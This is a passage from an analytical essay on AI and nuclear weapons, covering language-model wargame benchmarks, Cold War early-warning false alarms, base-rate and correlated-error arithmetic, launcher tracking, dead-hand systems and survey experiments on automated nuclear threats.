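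A staff officer's single query looks more like the benchmark than like Payne's game. But over a crisis lasting several days, the model might also receive the commander's aims, a deadline and a record of earlier exchanges, which would make the question more like the game. The benchmark's figure of under 2% therefore offers little reassurance about how a model would behave late in a real crisis.

### Steady answers and safe answers

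Gemini was by far the most consistent of the eight models in the benchmark, but it recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, at 58%, and refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of its answers. ERNIE, the model least inclined to nuclear options, gave the same answer all five times on only 49% of escalation prompts and was the least consistent on arms control.

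Consistency helps testers, because if a model gives the same bad advice every time, one run is enough to reveal it. But consistency can also mislead users. An officer who sees the same recommendation five times may take the repetition for confirmation, as if five advisers had agreed.

Repeating a question exposes some errors better than others. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistent answers can reveal invented facts, presumably because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. But repetition won't expose a false statement in the data the model has received. A model that summarised the target file for the school in Minab 20 times would probably have called it a naval facility every time.

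### What to infer from one answer

A single answer shows that a model can give certain advice in response to a certain wording, but not how often it would. A commander shouldn't treat that answer as the model's view, just as he wouldn't treat one throw of a die as the die's usual result.

Asking again helps, though less than people may expect. If five answers agree, the 95% limit used earlier for clean tests still allows the model to answer differently up to 45% of the time. Twenty matching answers lower the limit to 14%. A tool could run a question 20 times in the background, vary the wording and the order of the options, and show the officer how the answers split. If 12 favoured waiting and eight favoured a nuclear threat, he would know that the model offers little guidance and that his staff must decide by other means.

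Such a display could also mislead. If 17 of 20 answers favour a strike, the screen may show 85%, which looks like the probability that the strike is right. The figure is only the share of runs in which this model, with this information, recommended a strike.

An adviser can also repeat a question until the model gives the answer he wants. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. An adviser who already favours the threat and asks five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer that recommends it, and he can show his commander only that answer. The tool should therefore record every answer and send the whole set with any recommendation based on it.

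## False alarms and AI in nuclear early warning

An officer who receives a warning of a missile attack may have only minutes to judge whether it is real, whereas one planning next week's operations has time to ask a model the same question 20 times and see how the answers split. Warning systems produced several serious false alarms during the Cold War, and the records show what failed and how people found out. The records also allow a rough test of the claim that AI would make such alarms rarer or easier to recognise.

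### From launch to decision

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after false alarms in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the system should work in a real attack. Infrared satellites detect the missiles' burning rocket motors shortly after launch. Coastal radars pick up missiles fired from submarines within minutes, and radars in the far north pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take less.

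Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret history for the Pentagon, give the warning that each kind of sensor could provide:

| Sensor | What it detects | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat from a rocket motor | Perhaps 27 minutes for an intercontinental missile |
| Northern radars | An intercontinental missile in flight | About 15 minutes |
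| Coastal radars | A missile fired from a submarine | 3 to 7 minutes |

Sensors have improved since then, but a ground radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. For an intercontinental missile, that leaves roughly 12 minutes in which only satellites can detect the attack.

In 1980, officers used the available minutes for a series of conference calls. At any sign of a launch, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir quoted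 in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. The threat conferences took place about twice a week, and none involved an actual attack.

AI could help early-warning systems tell missiles from things that resemble them (discrimination), as Northrop Grumman's software is supposed to do. It could match satellite detections with radar tracks (sensor fusion), which Saltini and colleagues expect it to do faster and with fewer false positives. It could also spot odd readings that suggest an equipment fault (anomaly detection).

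### The alarms of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983

The radar at Thule, Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system misidentified as a possible missile threat. But the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering of unwanted echoes. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) gives a more dramatic version in which the signals indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The Pentagon history's account of that day does not include this figure.

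On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre showed a huge Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had been testing software with a simulated war, and the simulated data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

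Brzezinski's military assistant woke him to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six minutes for satellite data to show that the alarm was false.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not change as they would in a real attack, and the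 command posts' displays showed different attacks.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to test the lines. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and caused another false alarm. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

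Ending the alarm of 3 June took much longer than recognising that it was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming. According to declassified records, the whole episode lasted about 33 minutes, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

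Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet warning bunker south of Moscow when satellites signaled an American missile launch, followed by four more. He judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today, he later said that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing.

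Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the alarm to sunlight reflected off clouds, which could happen near the autumn equinox when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up. Their analysis was reprinted in Peace Magazine as *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to keep out background sunlight. Popular accounts probably exaggerate Petrov's part in preventing a war, since his superiors would also have had the radar data before deciding anything.

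Officials disagreed about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, and called SAC's order to start engines prudent. GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Crews can shut the engines down again, but the other side may see them start and respond. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether that could set off a chain reaction, and a defence official could not rule it out.

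The timing of the alarms was also lucky. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have been quicker to launch bombers, or do worse, if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

### How often an alarm is real

A supplier might say that its software detects 99.9% of attacks. An officer looking at an alarm needs a different number, the chance that an attack is under way now that the alarm has gone off. That depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are before anyone considers the alarm. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given period, d the chance that the system detects one, and f the chance of a false alarm in a period without one. Then

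P(attack given alarm) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of an attack in a given period (p) is 1 in 100,000, the probability that the system detects an attack (d) is 99.9%, and the probability of a false alarm in a period without an attack (f) is 0.1%. Over 10 million periods, there would be 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

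If each period is a day, these numbers imply an attack about every 270 years and a false alarm about every three years. Nobody knows the true rate of attack. The assumed false-alarm rate is not obviously too high, since NORAD's equipment caused two threat assessment conferences within seven months in 1979 and 1980.

Cutting false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm is real to 9%. Adding a second sensor with the same error rates as the first raises it to 91%, provided the alarm requires both sensors and their errors are independent. Both would then give a false alarm in the same period only once in a million periods (0.001 × 0.001), which leaves 10 false alarms in 10 million periods. The US requires detection by two independent sensor systems for this reason.

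An attack is more likely in a crisis. If its probability were 1 in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be real half the time. It makes sense to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but leaders' estimates of the probability then depend partly on their own fear.

Petrov considered the size of the attack, which the formula leaves out. Suppose 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing about five missiles would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of 25, reducing a 1% chance to about 0.04%. The same reasoning would have misled an officer in 1979, when the false alarm showed an enormous attack. It would also fail against an opponent who opened with a few missiles aimed at radars and command posts.

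### When two sensors share a fault

Two sensors that are wrong for the same reason give much less protection than two independent ones. Let s be the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a common cause and therefore appear on both. The rate at which both are wrong together is then roughly

s × f + f²

The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with 100 real attacks in 10 million periods.

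| Arrangement | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 0.1% false alarms | 10,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, 0.01% false alarms | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 110 | 48% |
| Two sensors, 10% of false alarms shared | 1,010 | 9% |

If even one in 100 false alarms has a cause that triggers both sensors, the chance that an alarm from both is real falls from 91% to 48%. If one in 10 does, adding the second sensor helps no more than cutting the first sensor's false alarm rate by a factor of 10.

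AI could introduce common causes of error into satellite and radar warnings. One model might process both the satellite and the radar data, so a flaw in it would affect both. Two separate models trained on the same simulated attacks might misidentify attacks in the same way. Satellites and radars would still measure different things, but the assessments that reach the command post would no longer be independent.

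The Cold War systems had similar weak points. In 1979 the screens at several command posts matched because they all showed the same false data. In 1980 SAC received data from the satellites and coastal radars directly as well as through NORAD, so its officers could see that those sensors had detected nothing. Data from the northern radars reached SAC only through NORAD, so SAC had no separate source to check it against.

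Fusion can also create errors by matching data that do not belong together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memo to the defense secretary, describes a radar test in March 1980 in which the system matched a simulated target as if it were real. Simulated data had caused the November 1979 alarm four months earlier. The radar site was not yet in service, so the Joint Chiefs did not count the error as a valid warning.

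Requiring two sensors would also let an attacker block a real alarm by disabling one of them. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the northern radars, but that officers could treat such interference as a sign of an attack. Satellites and radars also fail for ordinary reasons, so officers would need to know how often this happens to judge whether a lost sensor suggests an attack.

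### Training on attacks that never happened

Developers can check parts of a warning system against real launches. In 1966 and 1967, an experimental network that identified missiles by their effect on radio signals detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94%. But no one has data from a large nuclear attack, in which hundreds of missiles would rise together while the attacker jammed or destroyed sensors. A model must therefore learn to recognise one mostly from simulations, and testing it on more simulations shows only that it can recognise the kind of attack its designers expected.

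The false alarm of 1979 came from a simulation of a Soviet attack, and the data were convincing enough to give the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* its title. A model trained on simulated attacks would probably have been very confident that the attack was real, because the data would have looked just like its training data.

False alarms are hard to simulate because their causes are often unforeseen. The builders of the Thule radar seem not to have planned for echoes from the moon, and the designers of the Soviet warning satellites did not foresee sunlight reflecting off clouds. A simulation made by the same people would have left out both, so a model trained on it could have had an excellent false-alarm rate in testing and still failed in its first week of use.

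Recordings of ordinary days are a better source of harmless signals, and warning systems collect them constantly, though they may lack rare conditions. Examples of some faults are even harder to obtain. Four days after the alarm of 3 June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, although later analysis confirmed that the chip had caused the alarm.

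### How a summary can hide disagreement

Suppose software combines a satellite's and a radar's estimates of the chance of an attack, giving the satellite four times as much weight. If the satellite's estimate is 99% and the radar's is 5%, the combined score is about 80%, the same as if both estimates were 80%. The single score hides the difference between these situations, but an officer should react very differently to them, since contradictions between sources helped to expose several false alarms. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's processed data showed attacks that the sensors had not detected, and in 1983, Soviet satellites indicated launches that ground radars did not detect.

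When a satellite reports an intercontinental launch, the northern radars cannot detect the missile for about the first 12 minutes, even if it is real. After that, an empty radar screen is strong evidence of a false alarm. The summary "not confirmed by radar" would be accurate in both cases, but the officer needs to know whether the radar could have detected the missile yet.

Software that smooths over inconsistencies in its inputs could remove other clues that an alarm is false. In June 1980, officers noticed that the reported number of missiles kept changing and that the command posts saw different attacks. A program that combined those reports into one best estimate might have shown a steady attack of a few hundred missiles. A language model could hide the same discrepancies by writing, truthfully, that several command posts had received indications of a launch. Staff under time pressure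 tend to accept such a statement, especially if it comes with a high confidence score.

After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD and SAC made changes that helped their staff notice conflicting warning data. NORAD's staff had been unable to see what their system was sending to the other command posts, so engineers gave them a display of the outgoing messages. The engineers also changed the message used to test the communication lines so that it no longer looked like an attack report. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, but now told him under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. An AI summary of the warning data would undo some of these improvements unless the screen still showed the individual readings.

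### Whether better fusion would give leaders more time

Some former officials argue for using more AI in warning. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the US National Security Council, says that faster detection and data fusion might give a president more time and better information, and that a few minutes matter. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" (nuclear command, control and communications) but that the president must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi thinks false alarms are much harder to produce than before, but accepts that AI may introduce new ways to fail.

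Their argument is strongest for real objects that sensors misread. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, which led to a threat assessment conference. Software that assessed the object's speed, shape and altitude might have prevented the conference. Another followed in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise and one appeared to threaten an unusual area. Recognising those missiles would not have been enough, because they were real, but better tracking might have shown sooner where they would land.

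AI would have helped less in November 1979 and June 1980, when the false data came from NORAD's own equipment. A separate program without machine learning could have found the contradiction in seconds by comparing each warning with the raw sensor data. NORAD's repairs included a program that checked each outgoing message against its input. GAO put the cost of repairs to the chip, the test procedures and related problems at more than $16 million, but its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events had still not stopped by 1985.

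The warning satellites were new in 1983, so an AI model would probably have had few or no examples of sunlight reflected in this way to train on. A second sensor with a different view would have been more useful. The Soviet Union apparently began dedicating a geostationary satellite to early warning the next year, which would have provided that view.

Combining sensor data could help operators recognise and end false alarms much faster. On 3 June 1980, a shared display showing that no sensor had detected an attack might have ended the false alarm within a few minutes and kept the Pacific Command's aircraft on the ground.

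In a real attack, software can speed up the analysis, but radars still cannot detect a missile until it enters their field of view. Suppose a president relies on a fused assessment to launch 25 minutes before impact, when only satellites have detected anything. In the illustrative numbers, the chance that the alarm is real is then 1%, compared with 91% once radars also detect an attack. Waiting for the radars would leave about 15 minutes for the remaining calls, the decision and the order. With submarine-launched missiles, there may be too little time to wait.

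Better fusion of warning data gives a president more time to think only if he waits for independent confirmation. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, but nobody can recall a launched missile.

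## How AI can strengthen or weaken deterrence

The simple condition for deterrence, that the chance of retaliation times its cost exceeds the attacker's gain (p × C > G), assumes that the attacker will be safe if it holds back. That may not be true in a crisis. Let r be the chance that it suffers the same harm anyway, because the other side strikes first or launches by mistake. The condition then becomes

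(p − r) × C > G

If C is 1,000 and G is 50 in the same units, the threat works as long as p is more than 5 percentage points above r. It fails if p is close to zero, because the attacker expects to get away with attacking, or if r is nearly as high as p, because holding back no longer makes the attacker much safer.

AI can change every term. Better conventional weapons and planning can raise or lower the gain that a state expects from attacking. Missile defences can reduce C by stopping some of the retaliation. The chance of retaliation, p, depends on whether some weapons survive, a leader gives the order and the order reaches them. If those chances are 99%, 90% and 90%, p is about 80%. False alarms and forces on high alert raise r.

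All four numbers are the attacker's estimates, so a capability affects deterrence only through what the other government believes about it. A state with well-hidden submarines is in danger if its opponent wrongly thinks it can find them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe the usual view of nuclear theorists that contests between nuclear powers depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on a balance of forces. On this view, a lead in AI would not let a state force a nuclear rival to give up territory or accept regime change, because the rival would run almost any risk to prevent it. That limit holds only while the rival's second strike looks secure.

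### Finding 100 mobile launchers

An opponent could use software to search satellite and radar images for a state's mobile missile launchers. If the state has 100 launchers, and the opponent finds each one independently with probability f and destroys every one it finds, 100 × (1 − f) launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is f¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
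|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | effectively zero |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A detector that finds 90% of an opponent's launchers is almost useless for a disarming strike, because the launchers it misses could be used to retaliate. Most of the danger to deterrence comes from the last few percentage points, where progress is hardest to achieve and measure. By the rule of three, an attacker would need to find about 300 launchers in a row, all hiding as they would in war, to claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100.

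The opponent may also find a launcher but fail to destroy it because it drives away before the missile arrives. If the opponent finds 99 of 100 launchers and destroys 90% of those, about 11 survive, compared with one if it destroyed every launcher it found.

The calculation in the table treats the detection of each of the 100 launchers as independent, but the same satellites, software and weather affect them all. Suppose the opponent has a 99% chance of finding each launcher on four nights in five, and only a 54% chance on the fifth, when cloud is heavy. On average it still finds 90 launchers and 10 survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 38,000 to 29%. An average of 46 survive on cloudy nights, so an attacker that can check the weather will wait for a clear one.

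A shared error that the attacker doesn't know about has the opposite effect. If the images used to train its AI left out a new type of camouflage netting, the attacker may strike expecting one weapon to survive and face dozens. The defender can't rely on such errors, because it doesn't know which of its concealment methods still work either.

### What is known about tracking

Shanahan writes that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. No navy has published measurements suggesting that it can do this, though a navy that could would have strong reasons to keep that secret. The public evidence therefore supports concern about the effects of such a system but does not show that one exists.

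The nearest public figures for land vehicles are Maven's old score of about 60%, or under 30% in bad weather, and the Ukrainian drone maker's estimate that automatic targeting gets less than half of its targets. These figures cover vehicles in general and are weak evidence about classified systems built to find missile launchers. If they did apply to launchers, at least 40 in 100 would be missed.

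An attacker may not need to search for much of a nuclear force because, as the blogger pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, most weapons in peacetime, including mobile launchers, sit in known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. An attacker planning a surprise strike would have to locate only a few submarines and hit everything else before the other side could launch. If three submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, it finds all three 73% of the time. That leaves p at 27%, well above the 5% in the earlier example, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. To push p below 5%, the attacker would need a better than 98% chance of finding each submarine.

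### How a frightened state may respond

A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can act without proof that the threat is real. It can disperse its launchers, let subordinates launch without its approval, or plan to launch sooner.

Dispersal is the mildest of these options. If moving out of garrison cuts the chance of finding each launcher from 90% to 70%, 30 of 100 survive instead of 10. But launchers leaving their garrisons also look like preparation for an attack, and an opponent that thinks it can destroy them only while they are parked has a reason to strike before they scatter. Keeping them dispersed all the time avoids this danger but requires guarding nuclear weapons on the road.

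Delegated launch authority allows commanders to fire if they lose contact with their leaders. It strengthens deterrence when the leadership is more vulnerable than the launchers. If a strike on the leadership would leave only a 50% chance that any order gets out, the chance of retaliation without it cannot exceed 50%, however many missiles survive. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of nuclear threats, cites the danger that rogue officers could release weapons on their own. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing this authority in a year, the yearly risk of an unauthorised launch would be about 1 in 500.

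If a state launches its missiles before an attack lands, their survival matters less, but the state risks launching on a false alarm. An article in War on the Rocks criticises asking a president to decide whether to launch based on medium- or high-confidence sensor data before anyone has confirmed the attack, and proposes a "decide-under-attack" posture instead. That posture works only if enough weapons and communications would survive until the president decides, so good tracking by an opponent would undermine it.

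Building more launchers is slower but carries less risk of accidents. If an attacker has a 99% chance of finding each launcher, tripling the force from 100 to 300 cuts the chance that none survives from 37% to 5%. Firstpost's opinion piece *How AI Is Changing the Nuclear Arms Race* lists arms racing among the likely reactions to a rival's AI, along with higher alert levels and abandoning promises not to use nuclear weapons first. China is heading from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, though motives unrelated to AI could explain that growth just as well.

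Higher alert and delegation both raise r for the opponent, which has more to fear from a mistake even when it stays peaceful. This can all happen even if the tracking system doesn't work, as long as the side being tracked thinks it does.

### Disabling missiles before launch

A state can also try to stop missiles before launch by sabotaging their software, cutting their links to headquarters or attacking the launch sites. Cyber operations can have physical effects. The Stuxnet attack got into Iran's Natanz nuclear plant even though the plant's systems were not connected to the internet. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the preprint of Schwartz and Horowitz's study, attributes the attack to the United States and Israel. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities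 in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. None of these operations is known to have disabled a nuclear missile.

AI could help an attacker search an opponent's software for flaws, as some analysts propose doing for a state's own nuclear command systems. Launchers that share a flaw could all fail together. If 100 launchers run the same program, one exploit with an 80% chance of working has an 80% chance of stopping them all. A weapon with a separate 80% chance of stopping each launcher would leave about 20 working on average, with almost no chance of stopping all 100.

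A secret exploit also makes the two sides estimate the chance of retaliation differently. The owner cannot announce the exploit, because the opponent would then repair the flaw. So the owner may put the chance at 20% while the opponent, unaware of the flaw, puts it at 95%. Both then refuse to back down because they feel safe. Either would probably be more careful if it knew the other's estimate.

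Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran wargames, summarised in the preprint, with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who had an exploit that got them into the opponent's nuclear command system used it rather than keeping it in reserve. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Some might have launched without it, so the share alone doesn't show that the exploit made them bolder.

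Attacks on the ground carry a similar danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. The association says that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but one restrained response is weak evidence that the next would be restrained too.

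### Perimeter and the proposal for an American copy

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, in case a first strike killed its leaders. The system was inactive until switched on, after which it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

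Perimeter therefore automatically delegated the final decision to a person. It may still be active in some form, and War on the Rocks mentions media reports that it now uses AI. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, treats it as the one historical counterexample to his view that leaders would refuse to give a computer this power. It is only a partial counterexample, because the official in the bunker still had to decide.

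A system designed to retaliate even if a country's leaders are killed can be stabilising, because leaders who trust it don't have to launch on an uncertain warning. It also acts on actual explosions, which are much better evidence of an attack than forecasts of them. But it could mistake an accidental nuclear explosion near the capital for an attack if the explosion also cut communications.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and weaponised AI may leave the American command system too slow for a president to make a considered decision and send the order. They concluded that the United States might need its own Dead Hand, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they admitted the idea might seem unfathomable. O’Brien (2019) replied a month later in *Whither Skynet?*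 that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue".

The proposal addresses a real weakness, but much depends on what would trigger the system. If it waits for explosions, as Perimeter did, speed hardly matters, and the United States needs a few weapons and communication links that survive. American submarines already provide many of those. If it acts on warning data, it saves time but is exposed to the kinds of false alarms that moon echoes, faulty chips and sunlit clouds have caused, with nobody to notice that the data look odd.

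### Testing the credibility of automated threats

A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this risk doesn't affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed the computer to take it into account. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an aggressor could use automation to win territory, as well as to protect itself.

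They tested this with three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically once its sensors detected NATO's intervention. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

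In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public, surveyed in September 2023, estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike to be 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. Automation also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentence about who would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defend Estonia was no longer statistically significant.

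The third experiment surveyed 117 British Members of Parliament in October 2024, each of whom saw both versions. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for a machine, since nobody can bargain with it, or that backing down from an unprecedented system would have been easier to justify.

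In the first experiment, automation also raised by more than 13 points the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed out. In terms of the earlier condition, p and r rose by about the same amount, so holding back would have provided no extra safety. People still became more willing to hold back. They may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave way, or reacted to fear without comparing the two risks. The comparison of p and r is rough because it uses averages from two separate questions.

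The experiments also skip the hardest step for a real aggressor, which is convincing anyone that the system exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that no state would share the source code and that every state would have a reason to bluff. They think a threat could work even if it wasn't fully believed, though they didn't test this. They also call the effects "meaningful but modest". Because the scenario is an invasion, the results are limited evidence about whether automation would make a state safer from attack in ordinary times.

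Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not delegate the launch decision to AI, but that one might be tempted to if they feared a strike on the leadership or a rapid conventional defeat, or if a conventional war was going badly. Peter Singer, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, expects no government to delegate the decision, partly because the data to train such a system don't exist and an enemy would try to fool it. Four nuclear powers have pledged some degree of human control, but Russia has not.

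### Orlando's defence of hesitation

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, argues against Lowther and McGiffin in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, which quotes the article at length, he grants that the great advantage of a dead hand is certainty. The strike goes ahead even if any part of the command system fails, and that strengthens deterrence. He also accepts that decision time could shrink to three minutes.

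He objects that certainty removes what has kept deterrence from failing by accident. He draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reassess. People provide these partly through apparent defects, such as doubt, fear and a willingness to disobey instructions that don't make sense. He relies heavily on Petrov, whose superiors he thinks would almost certainly have ordered a launch. That claim is doubtful, but people also ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, so the argument doesn't depend on Petrov alone.

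Orlando comes closer to Schwartz and Horowitz when he concedes that an attacker can never be sure retaliation would wait for a hesitant human, since nobody can guarantee that states will obey a ban on AI launch decisions. He says this uncertainty makes an attack less likely, and compares it to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming capable of anything.

If he is right, a state gets much of the benefit from suspicion alone, without building the system. But that suspicion also raises r. An opponent that thinks a machine might launch at any moment has less reason to trust that its own restraint will keep it safe, and in a crisis it may take precautions that make everyone's forces quicker to fire.

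### Surer warning and stronger communications

Lin (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, says most opinion on AI and nuclear weapons is negative because people fear accidental escalation. He thinks this fear has some basis but covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, likewise finds that AI improves warning but adds new vulnerabilities.

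Better warning can help by reducing both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer false alarms mean fewer chances of a mistaken launch, which lowers r for the other side. If a serious false alarm happens every three years and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a launch, the yearly risk is about 1 in 3,000. Software that removed nine in ten of those alarms would cut it to about 1 in 30,000. Missing fewer attacks matters most to a state that must move its bombers or leaders before impact, because an attacker that expects to be detected can't count on hitting them before they move.

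Each state has an interest in its rival's warning system working well, because the rival's false alarms could lead to its own destruction. The United States is safer if Russian and Chinese officers can tell a reflection off a cloud from a missile launch. Early warning is therefore one of the few areas of military technology where a state might gain by helping its opponent.

Schwartz and Horowitz note that the benefit is smaller against a country with few missiles because there is less data for AI to process. The benefit also shrinks if leaders use faster analysis to decide sooner. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* favours integrating AI into other nuclear work but argues that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

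AI may offer a clearer gain in communications. If a president's order can travel by three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of surviving an attack, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one survives. If software that reroutes messages around damage raises each route's chance to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 97%. AI can also search a state's own command system for flaws before an enemy finds them.

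These gains make a government's orders more likely to get through, so it has less reason to take the riskier measures of delegating authority, building a dead hand or launching early. They also don't threaten the opponent's missiles, so the opponent has little reason to respond. The main risk is again correlated failure, because a flaw in one program that manages all three routes can close them together. Keeping at least one route simple and separate, such as the very-low-frequency radio that reaches submarines, would guard against that.

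### Verification, where one find is enough

AI can also help states check that others are complying with arms control agreements. The preprint cites proposals to use it to identify nuclear production sites and deployed weapons in satellite images. The need for such monitoring has grown since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired.

Verifying a treaty requires a far less capable detector than a first strike does. If software finds each hidden launcher only 30% of the time, an attack on 100 launchers that relied on it would leave about 70. If a state hid 10 launchers beyond a treaty's limit, the same software would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one, which is enough to expose the cheating. Software far too weak to threaten any state's second strike could therefore be good enough to support an agreement, provided the launchers don't all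 share one hiding place or one kind of netting, which could cause the software to miss them all together.

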